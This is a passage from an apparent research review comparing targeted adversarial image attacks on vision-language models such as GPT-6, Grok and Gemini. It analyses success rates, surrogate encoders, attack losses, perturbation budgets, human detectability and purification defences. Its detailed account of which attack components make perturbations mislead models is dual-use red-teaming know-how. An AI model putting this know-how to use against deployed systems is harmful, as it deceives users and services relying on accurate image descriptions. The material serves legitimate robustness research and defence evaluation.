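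The 18-point gap on Luna is harder to explain by chance, even allowing for it being the largest of several gaps. The share of Luna's descriptions with at least one keyword also fell, from 78% in the main comparison to 53% in the budget test. This suggests that the descriptions changed, not just the judge's scores. The provider may have updated the model between the two tests, or the researchers may have used newly generated images. The paper warns that providers update their models but doesn't connect this with Luna.

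Such shifts matter most when a comparison mixes old and new measurements. In the budget test, the M-Attack figures at epsilon 16, including the keyword rates, are identical to those in the main comparison, but the M-Attack-V2 figures are new. M-Attack-V2's lead on Luna is therefore 52 points in one table and 34 in the other.

It is also hard to tell from Luna's results how M-Attack-V2's finer settings affect success. When Zhao and colleagues varied the number of crops and the weight of the auxiliary images, the success rate on Luna ranged from 58 to 80% with no consistent trend. Even with fixed settings, repeated measurements ranged from 58 to 76%.

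The ranking of the attacks was more consistent than their success rates. On 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 led M-Attack by 25 percentage points on Astra, 26 on Sol and 29 on Luna, compared with 20, 21 and 52 points in the main comparison. These results are good evidence that M-Attack-V2 is stronger than M-Attack under this protocol, but they don't establish whether its success rate on Astra is 53%, 60% or 69%.

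### Saturated victims

On Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 91 to 100% of the time at every number of crops and every auxiliary weight that Zhao and colleagues tried. They call these victim models saturated, meaning that success is already so close to 100% that a better setting can barely raise it.

A setting can therefore have an effect even when the success rate on a saturated victim stays flat. On GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, raising the number of crops from 5 to 40 increased the success rate from about 60% to 70%. The same change may have improved the images shown to Grok just as much without changing the success rate. Including saturated victims in an average also makes an effect look smaller than it is on the other victims.

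Saturation depends on both the attack and the victim model. Gemini 3.8 Flash is saturated for M-Attack-V2, but M-Attack's success rate on it still varied enough to show how much step size matters. AttackVLM fails so consistently on commercial models that its results don't show the effect of changing its settings either.

A stricter measure can better distinguish attacks whose success rates are both near 100%. In the main comparison, M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 95% and 98% of images against Grok, a difference of three images. On 1,000 pairs, Grok's descriptions contained every keyword 38% of the time for M-Attack and 51% for M-Attack-V2.

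### Paired tests

When two attacks use the same image pairs, researchers can compare their results pair by pair. Pairs on which both attacks succeed or both fail don't show which attack is better, so McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which exactly one attack succeeded. If the attacks were equally good, each would succeed on about half of those pairs.

Shahgir and colleagues applied this test to PRAFAttack with and without SPARK's starting perturbation, on 3,000 pairs per victim model. On GPT-6.1 Sol, SPARK's perturbation raised the success rate from 26.2% to 30.6%, a gain of 4.3 percentage points with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 6.0. The interval implies that roughly 400 pairs succeeded only with SPARK's perturbation and roughly 265 only without it, a split that would almost never occur by chance if the two versions were equally effective.

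Treating the two results as separate samples would have given an interval of about ±2.3 points instead of ±1.7. Pairing therefore narrowed the interval almost as much as doubling the number of images would have.

Running many tests also produces false positives, because about one in 20 will look significant even if nothing has changed. Shahgir and colleagues ran 42 tests and used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Gains of 2.5 points or more in success rate remained significant after the correction, but gains of 1.7 and 2.0 points on two victim models did not, even with 3,000 pairs each.

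A paired test accounts for the choice of images and for random variation in individual answers. It cannot detect a change in the victim model between the two attacks' evaluations, so researchers need to run both at about the same time.

### Comparing frontier results across papers

GPT-6.1 Sol appears in two of these papers with very different results. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 61% of images in its own paper. PRAFAttack with five surrogate encoders succeeded on 32% in the SPARK paper. Almost everything about the two tests differs:

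| | M-Attack-V2 test | PRAFAttack test |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Zhao and colleagues | Shahgir and colleagues |
| Success rate on GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 32% |
| Threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Judge | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Image pairs | 100, from a 2017 competition collection | 1,000, from ImageNet |
| Surrogates | Four CLIP encoders | Three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and InternVL3's encoder |

The threshold alone could account for the gap. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered M-Attack's success rate by 25 points on GPT-4o and 32 on Gemini 2.0. The images matter too, since the same five-encoder PRAFAttack, with the same judge and threshold, succeeded on only 16% of ObjectNet pairs against GPT-6.1 Sol.

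When the two attacks are tested under the same protocol, their order reverses and PRAFAttack does better. Wang and colleagues, who developed PRAFAttack, compared them on 1,000 pairs with a threshold of 0.5. Against GPT-5.4, PRAFAttack succeeded on 60.8% of images and M-Attack-V2 on 36.9%. The rates were 70.2% and 43.8% on Gemini 3.1, and 76.5% and 70.2% on Claude 4.7. Shahgir and colleagues gave both attacks the same three surrogates and tested them on six open models, where PRAFAttack averaged 61.6% and M-Attack-V2 50.5%. None of these tests included GPT-6.1 Sol, but they make it unlikely that M-Attack-V2 is nearly twice as effective as PRAFAttack on that model.

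Results from different papers can agree closely when the protocols match. Wang and colleagues tested M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4 with 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5. Their success rates were within two points of those Yuan and colleagues measured with the same number of pairs and the same threshold.

Headline success rates can also obscure differences in what the attacker was allowed to do. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 97% against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack that reached 97% first queries the victim model to find which parts of the image influence its answers. The version that never queries the victim, a pure transfer attack, reached up to 93%.

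### How large a difference must be to count

These sources of error suggest a rough rule for victims that are not close to 0 or 100%:

- With 100 pairs per attack, a single difference should be at least 15 points. On GPT-6 Luna it should be at least 20, because repeated measurements there differed by 18.
- With 1,000 pairs and the same judge and threshold, 5 points is enough.
- With a paired test on about 3,000 pairs, corrected for the number of tests, 2.5 to 3 points is enough.
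- When the judge or threshold differs, the size of the difference says nothing reliable about which attack is better.

By this rule, the combined effect of crop averaging and auxiliary targets in M-Attack-V2's component ablation counts, but the effect of momentum on Luna does not.

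## Whether the surrogates or the method explain an attack's success

New attacks usually use different surrogates from earlier attacks. M-Attack uses three encoders and M-Attack-V2 uses four, while MPCAttack and PRAFAttack use five, two of which are not CLIP models. A higher success rate could therefore come from the surrogates or from the method, meaning the objective, the crops and the update rule. Only a few papers include a crossed comparison, which separates the two by running one method on several surrogate sets or several methods on one set.

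### What MPCAttack and PRAFAttack optimise

Both attacks use CLIP ViT-B/16, B/32 and G/14, the encoder of InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2. MPCAttack scales the embedding from each kind of encoder to length 1 and joins the three results into one long vector. Li and colleagues, who developed it, argue that optimising the joined features together keeps the perturbation from overfitting to one kind of encoder. But the cosine similarity of two such vectors is just the average of the three separate similarities:

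joined similarity = (1/3) · ( cos_CLIP + cos_InternVL3 + cos_DINOv2 )

Joining the features therefore adds nothing to the averaging that ensemble attacks already do. If MPCAttack is a better method than M-Attack, the reason is probably another difference between them. MPCAttack's loss is contrastive, so it falls both as the altered image gets closer to the target and as it gets further from the source. MPCAttack also uses InternVL3 to describe the target in words, and CLIP's embedding of that description makes up 40% of the target's CLIP features. Its update rule includes momentum, unlike M-Attack's.

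PRAFAttack keeps the usual similarity between final embeddings and adds terms for layers in the middle of the surrogates:

loss = (1 − final similarity) + sum over chosen layers of ( 0.5 · summary loss + 1.5 · patch loss )

The summary loss compares the vector in which a vision transformer collects information about the whole image. The patch loss compares only the 60% of patches that already match the target best, to avoid forced matches. The program computes a gradient from each layer, ranks the layers by how closely their gradients agree with the gradient from the final embeddings, and uses those ranked first, third and fifth. During the run, the target's resolution increases from 56 by 56 pixels to 112 by 112 and then to the full 224 by 224.

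Wang and colleagues, who developed PRAFAttack, removed its parts one at a time while keeping all five surrogates. Without the layer-selection part, average success on five victim models fell from 81% to 63%, and success on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36%. Removing either the coarse targets or the patch filter lowered average success by only 4 to 5 points, which is too small a drop to be sure of with 100 image pairs. Matching the middle layers therefore seems to be the most important part of the method.

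### M-Attack-V2 on three surrogate sets

Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with three sets of surrogates, changing nothing else: its own four CLIP encoders, those four plus InternVL3-1B and DINOv2-B, and MPCAttack's five encoders. They also ran MPCAttack with its own five encoders, using its developers' code. The victims were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three OpenAI models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol). The table gives the attack success rates on 100 image pairs.

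| Attack | Surrogates | Astra | Sol | Luna | Claude | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | Four CLIP | 60% | 61% | 76% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Four CLIP, InternVL3, DINOv2 | 73% | 75% | 83% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack's five | 74% | 62% | 81% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| MPCAttack | MPCAttack's five | 48% | 38% | 49% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows show the effect of the surrogates. Adding InternVL3 and DINOv2 raised success by 13 points on Astra, 14 on Sol and 7 on Luna. The last two rows show the effect of the method. With the same five encoders, M-Attack-V2 succeeded more often than MPCAttack, by 26 points on Astra, 24 on Sol and 32 on Luna. On these GPT-6 models, changing the method made about two to five times as much difference as adding the two encoders. The other three victims are saturated, so neither effect can be measured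 on them.

The evidence is stronger for the method's effect than for that of the extra encoders, because only the method's lead is larger than the variation between repeated runs of M-Attack-V2. In another experiment, M-Attack-V2 with its four CLIP encoders reached 69% on both Astra and Sol. Measured against that result, the extra encoders would add only 4 points on Astra and 6 on Sol. The success rate on Sol also fell from 75% to 62% between two encoder sets that differ mainly in whether they include the LAION version of CLIP B/32. That encoder may matter for Sol, or the drop may be noise about as large as the gain from the extra encoders.

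Li and colleagues provide better evidence that the extra encoders help, because they used 1,000 images. They gave M-Attack and FOA-Attack the same three kinds of encoder as MPCAttack and tested them on four open victims. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | Its usual surrogates | CLIP, InternVL3 and DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 44.1% | 51.6% |
| FOA-Attack | 48.6% | 58.1% |
| MPCAttack | – | 63.3% |

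The broader set of surrogates added 7.5 points to M-Attack and 9.5 to FOA-Attack. MPCAttack had led FOA-Attack by almost 15 points when each used its usual surrogates, but nearly two-thirds of that lead disappeared once both had the same kinds of encoder. Most of the remaining lead came from one victim model, GLM-4.1V, where MPCAttack led by 58% to 42%. The two attacks were within 5 points on the other three. The method accounted for 11.7 points of MPCAttack's 19-point lead over M-Attack, more than the surrogates did.

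One of the four victims was InternVL3-8B, a larger model from the same family as one of the added surrogates. Some of the gain on this victim may come from a close match between encoders, which an attacker could not count on with a commercial model. But M-Attack also gained almost 10 points on LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, so a match with InternVL3 can't fully explain the gains.

### A rerun with three shared encoders

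Shahgir and colleagues compared M-Attack-V2, MPCAttack and PRAFAttack using the same three surrogates: CLIP ViT-B/16, the LAION version of CLIP ViT-B/32, and DINOv2. Each attack ran for 300 steps at epsilon 16. The victims were six open models: Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, GLM-4.6V, Kimi-VL and Phi-4. The table gives average success rates on three collections of 1,000 pairs. The last column comes from a separate run of PRAFAttack with its usual five encoders.

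| Images | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | PRAFAttack | PRAFAttack, five encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, main test | 50.5% | 48.5% | 61.6% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet, other classes | 49.7% | 44.7% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| ObjectNet | 30.7% | 31.6% | 43.0% | 53.6% |

M-Attack-V2 lost nearly all of its large lead over MPCAttack. It was 2 points ahead in the main test, 5 points ahead on the other ImageNet classes and 1 point behind on ObjectNet.

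PRAFAttack had a much steadier lead. It beat M-Attack-V2 on every victim in every collection, by 6.5 to 14.8 points, even though M-Attack-V2 averaged over ten crops at each step. The attacks used the same surrogates, so this advantage must come from the method.

An experiment with SPARK, a trained generator from the same researchers, further isolates the effect of the loss. They trained one version with PRAFAttack's loss and another with MPCAttack's contrastive loss, keeping the surrogates, network and other training settings the same. The version trained with PRAFAttack's loss succeeded on 53.4% of the main test pairs, and the other on 41.6%. This gap of about 12 points is close to PRAFAttack's 13-point lead over MPCAttack in the rerun, even though both SPARK versions used the same update procedure. This suggests that most of PRAFAttack's advantage comes from its loss.

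### Why M-Attack-V2's lead shrank

The two tests of M-Attack-V2 against MPCAttack differ in several ways, and the published results don't single out one cause.

The stricter threshold in the rerun (0.5 instead of 0.3) is probably not the main reason the results differ, because M-Attack-V2 also led clearly in keyword matching, which Zhao and colleagues measured separately. With six surrogates, M-Attack-V2 got every target keyword into 29% of Astra's descriptions and 28% of Sol's, compared with 8% and 7% for MPCAttack. In the rerun, even the average similarity scores were almost level, at 0.470 for M-Attack-V2 and 0.460 for MPCAttack.

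The victims may explain more. M-Attack-V2 led only on OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and the rerun included no OpenAI victims. The nearest test is the comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which MPCAttack succeeded on 38.3% of images against GPT-5.4 and M-Attack-V2 on 36.9%. MPCAttack was ahead on all 12 of their victims, by 6 points on average. They ran the older attacks with the default settings from the original papers, which would give MPCAttack five encoders and M-Attack-V2 four. MPCAttack's better surrogates could therefore have hidden an advantage in M-Attack-V2's method on GPT-5.4. But to hide a lead of 24 to 32 points, the surrogates would have had to add considerably more than the 7 to 14 points measured on the GPT-6 models.

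The effect of changing the surrogates is less clear. The three shared encoders did not include InternVL3's, so MPCAttack lost one of its three kinds of surrogate. That should have hurt MPCAttack and widened M-Attack-V2's lead. But both attacks also lost CLIP G/14 and OpenAI's version of CLIP B/32, and perhaps M-Attack-V2 gains more from a large set of surrogates than MPCAttack does. A method's advantage can depend on the number of surrogates. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, FRA-Attack beat M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4 with three encoders but not with one.

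The rankings may also depend on who ran the attacks. MPCAttack, M-Attack-V2 and PRAFAttack each came first overall in their own developers' tests. This could arise without any unfairness, since researchers know best how to set up their own method and may miss a detail of someone else's. Shahgir and colleagues developed none of the three, so their ranking is more neutral, but they also ran each attack with different surrogates from those its developers had used. Only PRAFAttack came first both in its developers' tests and in the rerun.

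### From three encoders to five

PRAFAttack's own results show that surrogates still matter a great deal when the method is good. Its average success rate in the main test rose from 61.6% with three encoders to 72.6% with five, and it gained almost as much on the other two collections. The gain from better surrogates was therefore about as large as PRAFAttack's lead over M-Attack-V2 on the shared set. (The five-encoder set also takes far more computation.)

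The number of encoders is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. At 5 points per doubling, the rate used earlier to illustrate the logarithmic law, going from three encoders to five would add less than 4 points. The choice of encoders also changed. The larger set adds InternVL3's encoder and the large CLIP G/14, and replaces the LAION version of B/32 with OpenAI's. The largest gain, almost 14 points, was on InternVL3.5, which is related to one of the new surrogates. But every victim gained at least 8 points, so the benefit was not confined to that family.

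### The experiment that would settle the question

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more factors. Here it would run M-Attack-V2, MPCAttack and PRAFAttack on four surrogate sets: three CLIP encoders alone, the same three with DINOv2, with InternVL3, and with both. These 12 combinations would show how much each method and each added encoder contributes. They would also show whether the contributions depend on each other, which statisticians call an interaction. For two methods A and B, it is

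interaction = (A's gain from the extra encoders) − (B's gain from the extra encoders)

If the interaction between method and surrogates is near zero, their effects add up, but if it is large, the gain from each depends on the other and can't be stated as a fixed number of points. The interaction can't be calculated from Zhao and colleagues' table because they did not run MPCAttack on the four CLIP encoders.

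Estimating an interaction precisely takes many images because it combines four success rates. If each rate were near 60% and measured on a separate sample of 100 pairs, the interaction's margin of error would be about 19 points, larger than most of the effects in this section. With 1,000 pairs per sample, it would be about 6 points, and using the same pairs for every combination should reduce it further.

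The victims should include GPT-6 Astra and Sol, where M-Attack-V2 had its large lead, and several of the open models where it did not. One team should run all three attacks from their developers' code, query each victim over a short period, and report average scores as well as success at both thresholds. MPCAttack's captions come from InternVL3, and the team would have to keep them in all four sets so that only the encoders change. A second round with the same number of gradient computations for each attack would show how much of M-Attack-V2's success comes from its ten crops.

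If M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack on the GPT-6 models with every surrogate set but not on the open models, the choice of victim models would explain why the two tests disagree. If it had a lead only with the larger surrogate sets, that would suggest the surrogates were the reason. If it had no large lead anywhere, the most likely explanation would be a detail of how Zhao and colleagues ran MPCAttack, or a change in the GPT-6 models since then.

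## How success depends on the perturbation budget

Nearly all the comparisons so far held the perturbation budget at 16, so the budget could not explain why one attack beat another. To measure the budget's effect, Zhao and colleagues ran five attacks at epsilon 4, 8 and 16 on 100 image pairs. Each cell gives the attack success rates at the three budgets, in that order.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
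|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 2, 1, 2% | 2, 2, 3% | 0, 2, 2% | 0, 1, 1% | 0, 0, 1% |
| SSA-CWA | 4, 2, 11% | 2, 7, 12% | 5, 5, 13% | 1, 2, 10% | 1, 7, 26% |
| AnyAttack | 0, 3, 28% | 0, 5, 19% | 2, 7, 22% | 1, 9, 34% | 1, 9, 49% |
| M-Attack | 4, 23, 40% | 8, 18, 40% | 6, 12, 24% | 9, 47, 88% | 24, 75, 95% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 13, 44, 68% | 20, 51, 64% | 19, 49, 58% | 20, 69, 94% | 57, 98, 100% |

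Raising epsilon from 4 to 8 improved M-Attack-V2 by 30 to 49 points on every victim model. The two extra encoders added less (7 to 14 points on the GPT-6 models), and M-Attack-V2's lead over M-Attack on 1,000 pairs was also smaller (25 to 29 points). Quadrupling the budget did not improve AttackVLM.

### What a larger budget multiplies

A linear approximation explains why the budget helps some attacks and not others. Let s be the pattern of the perturbation, with each pixel's change written as a fraction of epsilon between −1 and 1. Let g be the victim's own gradient, which the attacker cannot see. The perturbation then moves the victim's embedding toward the target by roughly

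shift ≈ ε · ( s · g )

The attacker computes s on the surrogates. If s also points partly along g, doubling epsilon doubles the shift, but if the two are unrelated, their product is close to zero and a larger epsilon barely increases the shift.

AttackVLM fits the second case. At epsilon 16 it changed pixel values by an average of 9.4 levels, almost as much as M-Attack-V2 (9.9 levels), yet it never succeeded on more than 3% of images. The share of descriptions with at least one target keyword stayed between 12 and 18% at every budget, about what chance matches would produce. The 2016 study of five image classifiers also found that larger perturbations did not make targeted attacks succeed when they were computed on a single classifier.

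However, an attack that scores near zero at a small budget doesn't necessarily belong in this group. At epsilon 4, AnyAttack did no better than AttackVLM, but at 16 it succeeded on 19 to 49% of images. Its perturbations were presumably shifting the victims' embeddings at smaller budgets too, but not enough to change the descriptions to the judge's satisfaction. The keyword rates already showed a difference at epsilon 8, where AnyAttack succeeded on only 3 to 9% of images but 24 to 34% of the descriptions contained a target keyword, compared with 13 to 14% for AttackVLM.

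### Where the curve is steep

Suppose that each image pair has a smallest budget at which the attack works on it. The success rate at a given epsilon is then the share of pairs whose smallest budget is no larger than that. On Grok 4.7, M-Attack-V2 would need at most 4 levels for 57 of the 100 pairs, between 4 and 8 for another 41, and more than 8 for only two. On GPT-6 Astra the corresponding numbers are 13, 31 and 24, and the remaining 32 pairs would need more than 16. (This is only approximate, because the researchers ran the attack afresh at each budget and the victims' answers vary.)

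The budget at which success climbs fastest therefore depends on the victim. Li and colleagues found an even wider spread when they tested M-Attack on older models:

| Victim | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% |

Most of M-Attack's gain in success came between epsilon 4 and 8 on GPT-4o, and between 8 and 16 on Claude 3.5. Testing only at epsilon 8 would therefore make Claude 3.5 look safe from the attack, and testing only at 16 would miss that the attack works nearly as well on GPT-4o with half the budget.

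Success at a given budget also depends on the attack. On four of the five newer victims, M-Attack-V2 at epsilon 8 did at least as well as M-Attack at epsilon 16, though its leads on Astra and Grok were only a few points. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash, where M-Attack-V2 reached 69% with the smaller budget and M-Attack reached 88% with the larger one. On most of these models, then, improving the attack helped about as much as doubling the budget. At the low end, the better attack made up for less of the difference in budget, and M-Attack-V2 at epsilon 4 did clearly worse on Grok and Gemini than M-Attack at epsilon 8.

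The gains from the second doubling of epsilon, from 8 to 16, are less certain than those from the first. M-Attack-V2 gained 24 points on Astra, 13 on Sol and 9 on Luna, but only the gain on Astra exceeds the 15-point threshold for a comparison on 100 pairs. On Luna, results at epsilon 16 ranged from 58 to 76% between experiments, so the second doubling could have added between 9 and 27 points. On Grok, the success rate is already saturated at epsilon 8, which leaves no room for a second gain.

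Doubling epsilon from 8 to 16 mattered much more with a different attack and a stricter judge. Shahgir and colleagues ran PRAFAttack with three surrogates against six open models, and its average success rate rose from 22.5% at epsilon 8 to 61.6% at epsilon 16. On the harder ObjectNet photographs, the rate rose from 19.3% to 43.0%. The judge's higher success threshold (0.5 instead of 0.3) may explain part of the difference from the earlier results.

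Doubling PRAFAttack's steps from 300 to 600 at epsilon 8 raised its success rate to only 25.0%, recovering less than 3 of the 39 percentage points lost by halving the perturbation budget.

The 2024 tests with 12 CLIP surrogates can't isolate the effect of the budget, because Liu and colleagues also loosened the definition of success when they raised epsilon from 8 to 16.

### Why a perturbation cannot simply be turned down

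The linear approximation suggests that halving a perturbation made at epsilon 16 would give a good one at epsilon 8. Shahgir and colleagues tested this with SPARK, their trained generator, which succeeded on 53.4% of images at epsilon 16. They reduced its perturbations to epsilon 8 in three ways and compared the results with those of a version trained at epsilon 8 from the start.

| Perturbation at epsilon 8 | Success rate |
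|---|---|
| Trained at 16, every value halved | 2.6% |
| Trained at 16, final values clipped to 8 | 3.8% |
| Trained at 16, values clipped to 8 after every pass | 5.3% |
| Trained at 8 | 22.1% |

Halving a perturbation weakens every part of it in proportion, whereas clipping reduces only the strong parts. Clipping after every pass also lets the network adjust to what remains. None of these methods worked nearly as well as the generator trained for the smaller budget, which did about as well as PRAFAttack's 300 optimisation steps.

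At least for this generator, the best patterns at epsilon 8 and epsilon 16 therefore differ in more than strength. With a large budget, an attack can presumably use features that the encoders detect only above a certain strength, and halving the perturbation would make those features too weak to detect. The equation above describes small changes to a fixed pattern, whereas a real attack produces a new pattern for each budget.

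When comparing budgets or assessing defences, it matters whether a perturbation was made for a smaller limit or weakened afterwards. An attacker who knows the limit in advance can plan for it, but if a defender weakens a finished perturbation, the attack's success may fall much more than the reduction in size suggests.

### Whether people can see epsilon 16

Papers on these attacks often describe their perturbations as imperceptible. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking people to label each of 50 images, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, as "perturbed" or "clean". They averaged the results over ten groups of participants.

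| | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images labelled "perturbed" | 27.4% | 42% |
| Clean images labelled "perturbed" | 6.9% | 2% |

The paper emphasises that participants missed 58% of the altered images at epsilon 16 even though they knew what to look for. But they were cautious about labelling an image "perturbed", and were right about 95% of the time when they did so at epsilon 16. The 58% partly reflects this caution, so it overstates how well the perturbations were hidden.

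Signal detection theory separates caution from the ability to see a difference. Its measure of that ability is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. Here it comes to about 1.85 at epsilon 16 and 0.88 at epsilon 8. Under the usual assumptions, people who had no preference for either answer would have labelled about 82% of the images correctly at epsilon 16 and 67% at epsilon 8, where guessing gives 50%.

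Someone looking for a perturbation can therefore sometimes notice one at epsilon 16. It may still go unnoticed in ordinary use, where nobody is looking for one and nearly every picture is clean. Human review would also be a poor filter. If one image in 1,000 were altered, reviewers with these error rates would flag about 20 clean images per 1,000 checked and would catch the altered one less than half the time.

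The study doesn't cover every kind of image. In a separate test at epsilon 16, Zhao and colleagues attacked chest X-rays and succeeded on 97% of them against GPT-4o, 83% against Claude 3.7 and 95% against Gemini 2.5. These rates are similar to or higher than those for photographs. The perturbation may be easier to see on X-rays, however, because they have large smooth areas with little texture to hide it.

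A victim model can detect signs of the perturbation and still report the wrong content. GPT-o3, which can reason about an image and zoom in on parts of it, sometimes remarked on suspicious artefacts. In one case it described the centre of the image as uncertain and inspected it more closely, but its final answer was still close to the target. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images against this model.

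### Why the maximum change is a poor measure of visibility

Epsilon limits how much each pixel value can change, regardless of how many values change, whether neighbouring values change together, or what the underlying picture looks like. With the same budget of 16 levels, brightening a whole photograph looks like a slight change in exposure, while brightening and darkening alternate blocks of a clear sky produces an obvious pattern.

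Zhao and colleagues' second study compared four attacks, all at epsilon 16. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. All 40 were perturbed, but participants were told that exactly half were, and each picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. The percentages below must therefore average 50, so they rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would detect each one.

| Attack | Share picked as perturbed | Average change per pixel value |
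|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 13.8 levels |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.0 levels |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 9.7 levels |
| M-Attack | 30% | 7.7 levels |

At the same epsilon, people picked AnyAttack's images more than twice as often as those from either version of M-Attack. The average pixel change explains only part of this difference, because SSA-CWA changed pixels slightly more than AnyAttack, but people picked its images much less often. Li and colleagues describe AnyAttack's perturbations as template-like, and a repeated pattern is probably easier to notice than irregular noise of the same size.

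The two most successful attacks of the four were also the hardest to see, so a more successful attack isn't necessarily more visible. However, none of the four controlled visibility directly. M-Attack-V2 limits how much each pixel value can change, but its objective doesn't measure how the picture looks to a person.

Even the number can mean different things in different papers. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (GDA), epsilon is the average limit over the whole picture. The attack gives every pixel a small basic allowance and shares out the rest according to a map, M, of the regions that best match a caption of the picture:

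limit at a pixel = r · ε + (1 − r) · ε · ( M at that pixel / average of M )

With the paper's settings, epsilon 8 and r = 0.2, the limit on how much a pixel may change is at least 1.6 levels everywhere. If the map marked a quarter of the picture evenly and nothing else, pixels in that quarter could change by up to 27 levels. Real maps vary more smoothly, but the limit can still be far above 8 in the marked regions, which cover the main objects, where people tend to look.

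The paper limits the attacks it compares with GDA to changes of 8 levels at every pixel. GDA's limit is also 8 on average, but it is higher where changes matter most. GDA misled GPT-5.4 on 81.7% of images, compared with 63.7% for VT-Attack, the best of the others. Part of that lead may come from the higher limit in those areas. A test that also capped GDA at 8 levels per pixel would show how much.

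At the other extreme, a large enough budget lets the attacker create a new image rather than slightly alter the source. An attacker can always mix some of the target picture t into the source x by adding δ = w · (t − x), where w is the target's share of the mixture. Two pixel values differ by at most 255, so a budget of 16 allows a mixture with about 6% of the target. A budget of 64 allows 25%, and 128 allows an equal mixture, in which a person would see both pictures. At 255 the attacker can replace the source entirely, so a model that described the target would be correct.

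Attacks at epsilon 16 are well short of that point, but they differ only in degree. Zhao and colleagues observe that successful perturbations tend to contain clearer shapes from the target than failed ones. As budgets grew, a sweep would measure more of how well an attacker can draw the target and less of how differently people and models see the same picture. One safeguard is to count visibly damaged images as failures. In their tests of open models, Liu and colleagues rejected an attack if GPT-4 judged the image to be badly corrupted, even when the victim model had reported the target.

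### Preprocessing as a cut in the budget

Services often compress or resize images before passing them to a model, and a defender can add stronger cleaning. These operations remove part of the perturbation, which in effect reduces the attacker's budget after the attack is finished. Zhao and colleagues tested two of these operations on M-Attack-V2 at epsilon 16, but only against older victim models.

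| Preprocessing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Diffusion purification, mild | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Diffusion purification, strong | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of smooth and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At quality 75, the rounding steps in the standard brightness table range from about 5 for some smooth patterns to about 60 for the finest. M-Attack-V2's perturbations have a root-mean-square size of about 11 levels. If they were spread evenly over all the patterns, rounding would preserve most of the smooth part and remove much of the fine part.

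This probably explains why JPEG compression reduced the attack's success so little on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. If the fine part of a gradient is mostly specific to one surrogate, as Yuan and colleagues argue, losing it should hardly reduce transfer. The 15-point drop on Gemini 2.5 is just large enough to distinguish from chance with 100 pairs, so the effect of compression isn't equally small on every model.

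Diffusion purification, done here with DiffPure, adds random noise to the picture and then removes it with an image generator. The noise masks the perturbation, and the generator fills in what a natural picture would probably contain. The mild setting used 25 noise steps and the strong one 75. On the common 1,000-step schedule, the mild setting would add noise of about 12 levels, about as much as the attack, and the strong setting about 31 levels, nearly three times as much as the attack.

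In terms of success rate, these losses are equivalent to using a smaller budget. On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded on 91% of images after JPEG, 43% after mild purification and 4% after strong purification. Interpolating between Li and colleagues' results at epsilon 4, 8 and 16 in the earlier sweep gives roughly the same rates without preprocessing at epsilon 13, epsilon 5 and somewhere below epsilon 4, respectively. The equivalence applies only to the outcome, because preprocessing doesn't shrink every part of a perturbation equally. SPARK's results also show that an attack planned for a small budget can do far better than one planned for a large budget and cut down afterwards.

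A better attack can recover some of the success lost to purification. After mild purification, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 72% of images against GPT-4o, compared with M-Attack's 43%. In Liu and colleagues' tests on classifiers at epsilon 8, enlarging the ensemble raised success by more than 70% against HGD, a network trained to remove adversarial noise. After strong purification, the differences between attacks nearly disappeared, with M-Attack-V2 reaching 6 to 8% success on the three victim models and AnyAttack 3 to 7%.

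None of the attacks in the purification test took the defence into account. An attacker who expected purification could include it in the optimisation, as *Omni-Attack* does with compression, and this could raise the success rates in the table. But differentiating through a diffusion model takes much more computation than compressing an image.

Strong purification also removes real detail from the image, an effect the experiment did not measure. Zhao and colleagues remark that at this setting the process approaches regenerating the image. Noise of 30 levels hides small print, distant faces and faint marks on an X-ray as thoroughly as it hides a perturbation, and the generator replaces them with plausible detail that may be wrong. The 7% success rate measures how often the victim described the attacker's target, not how often it described the original picture correctly.

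A defender would also have to purify unaltered pictures and check how much worse the model's answers became, especially on tasks that depend on fine detail. Strong purification may be acceptable for a service that only needs to know whether a photograph shows a dog or a cake, but for one that reads receipts, screenshots or medical scans, it could cause more errors than the attacks it prevents would.

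## Whether more optimisation steps improve transfer

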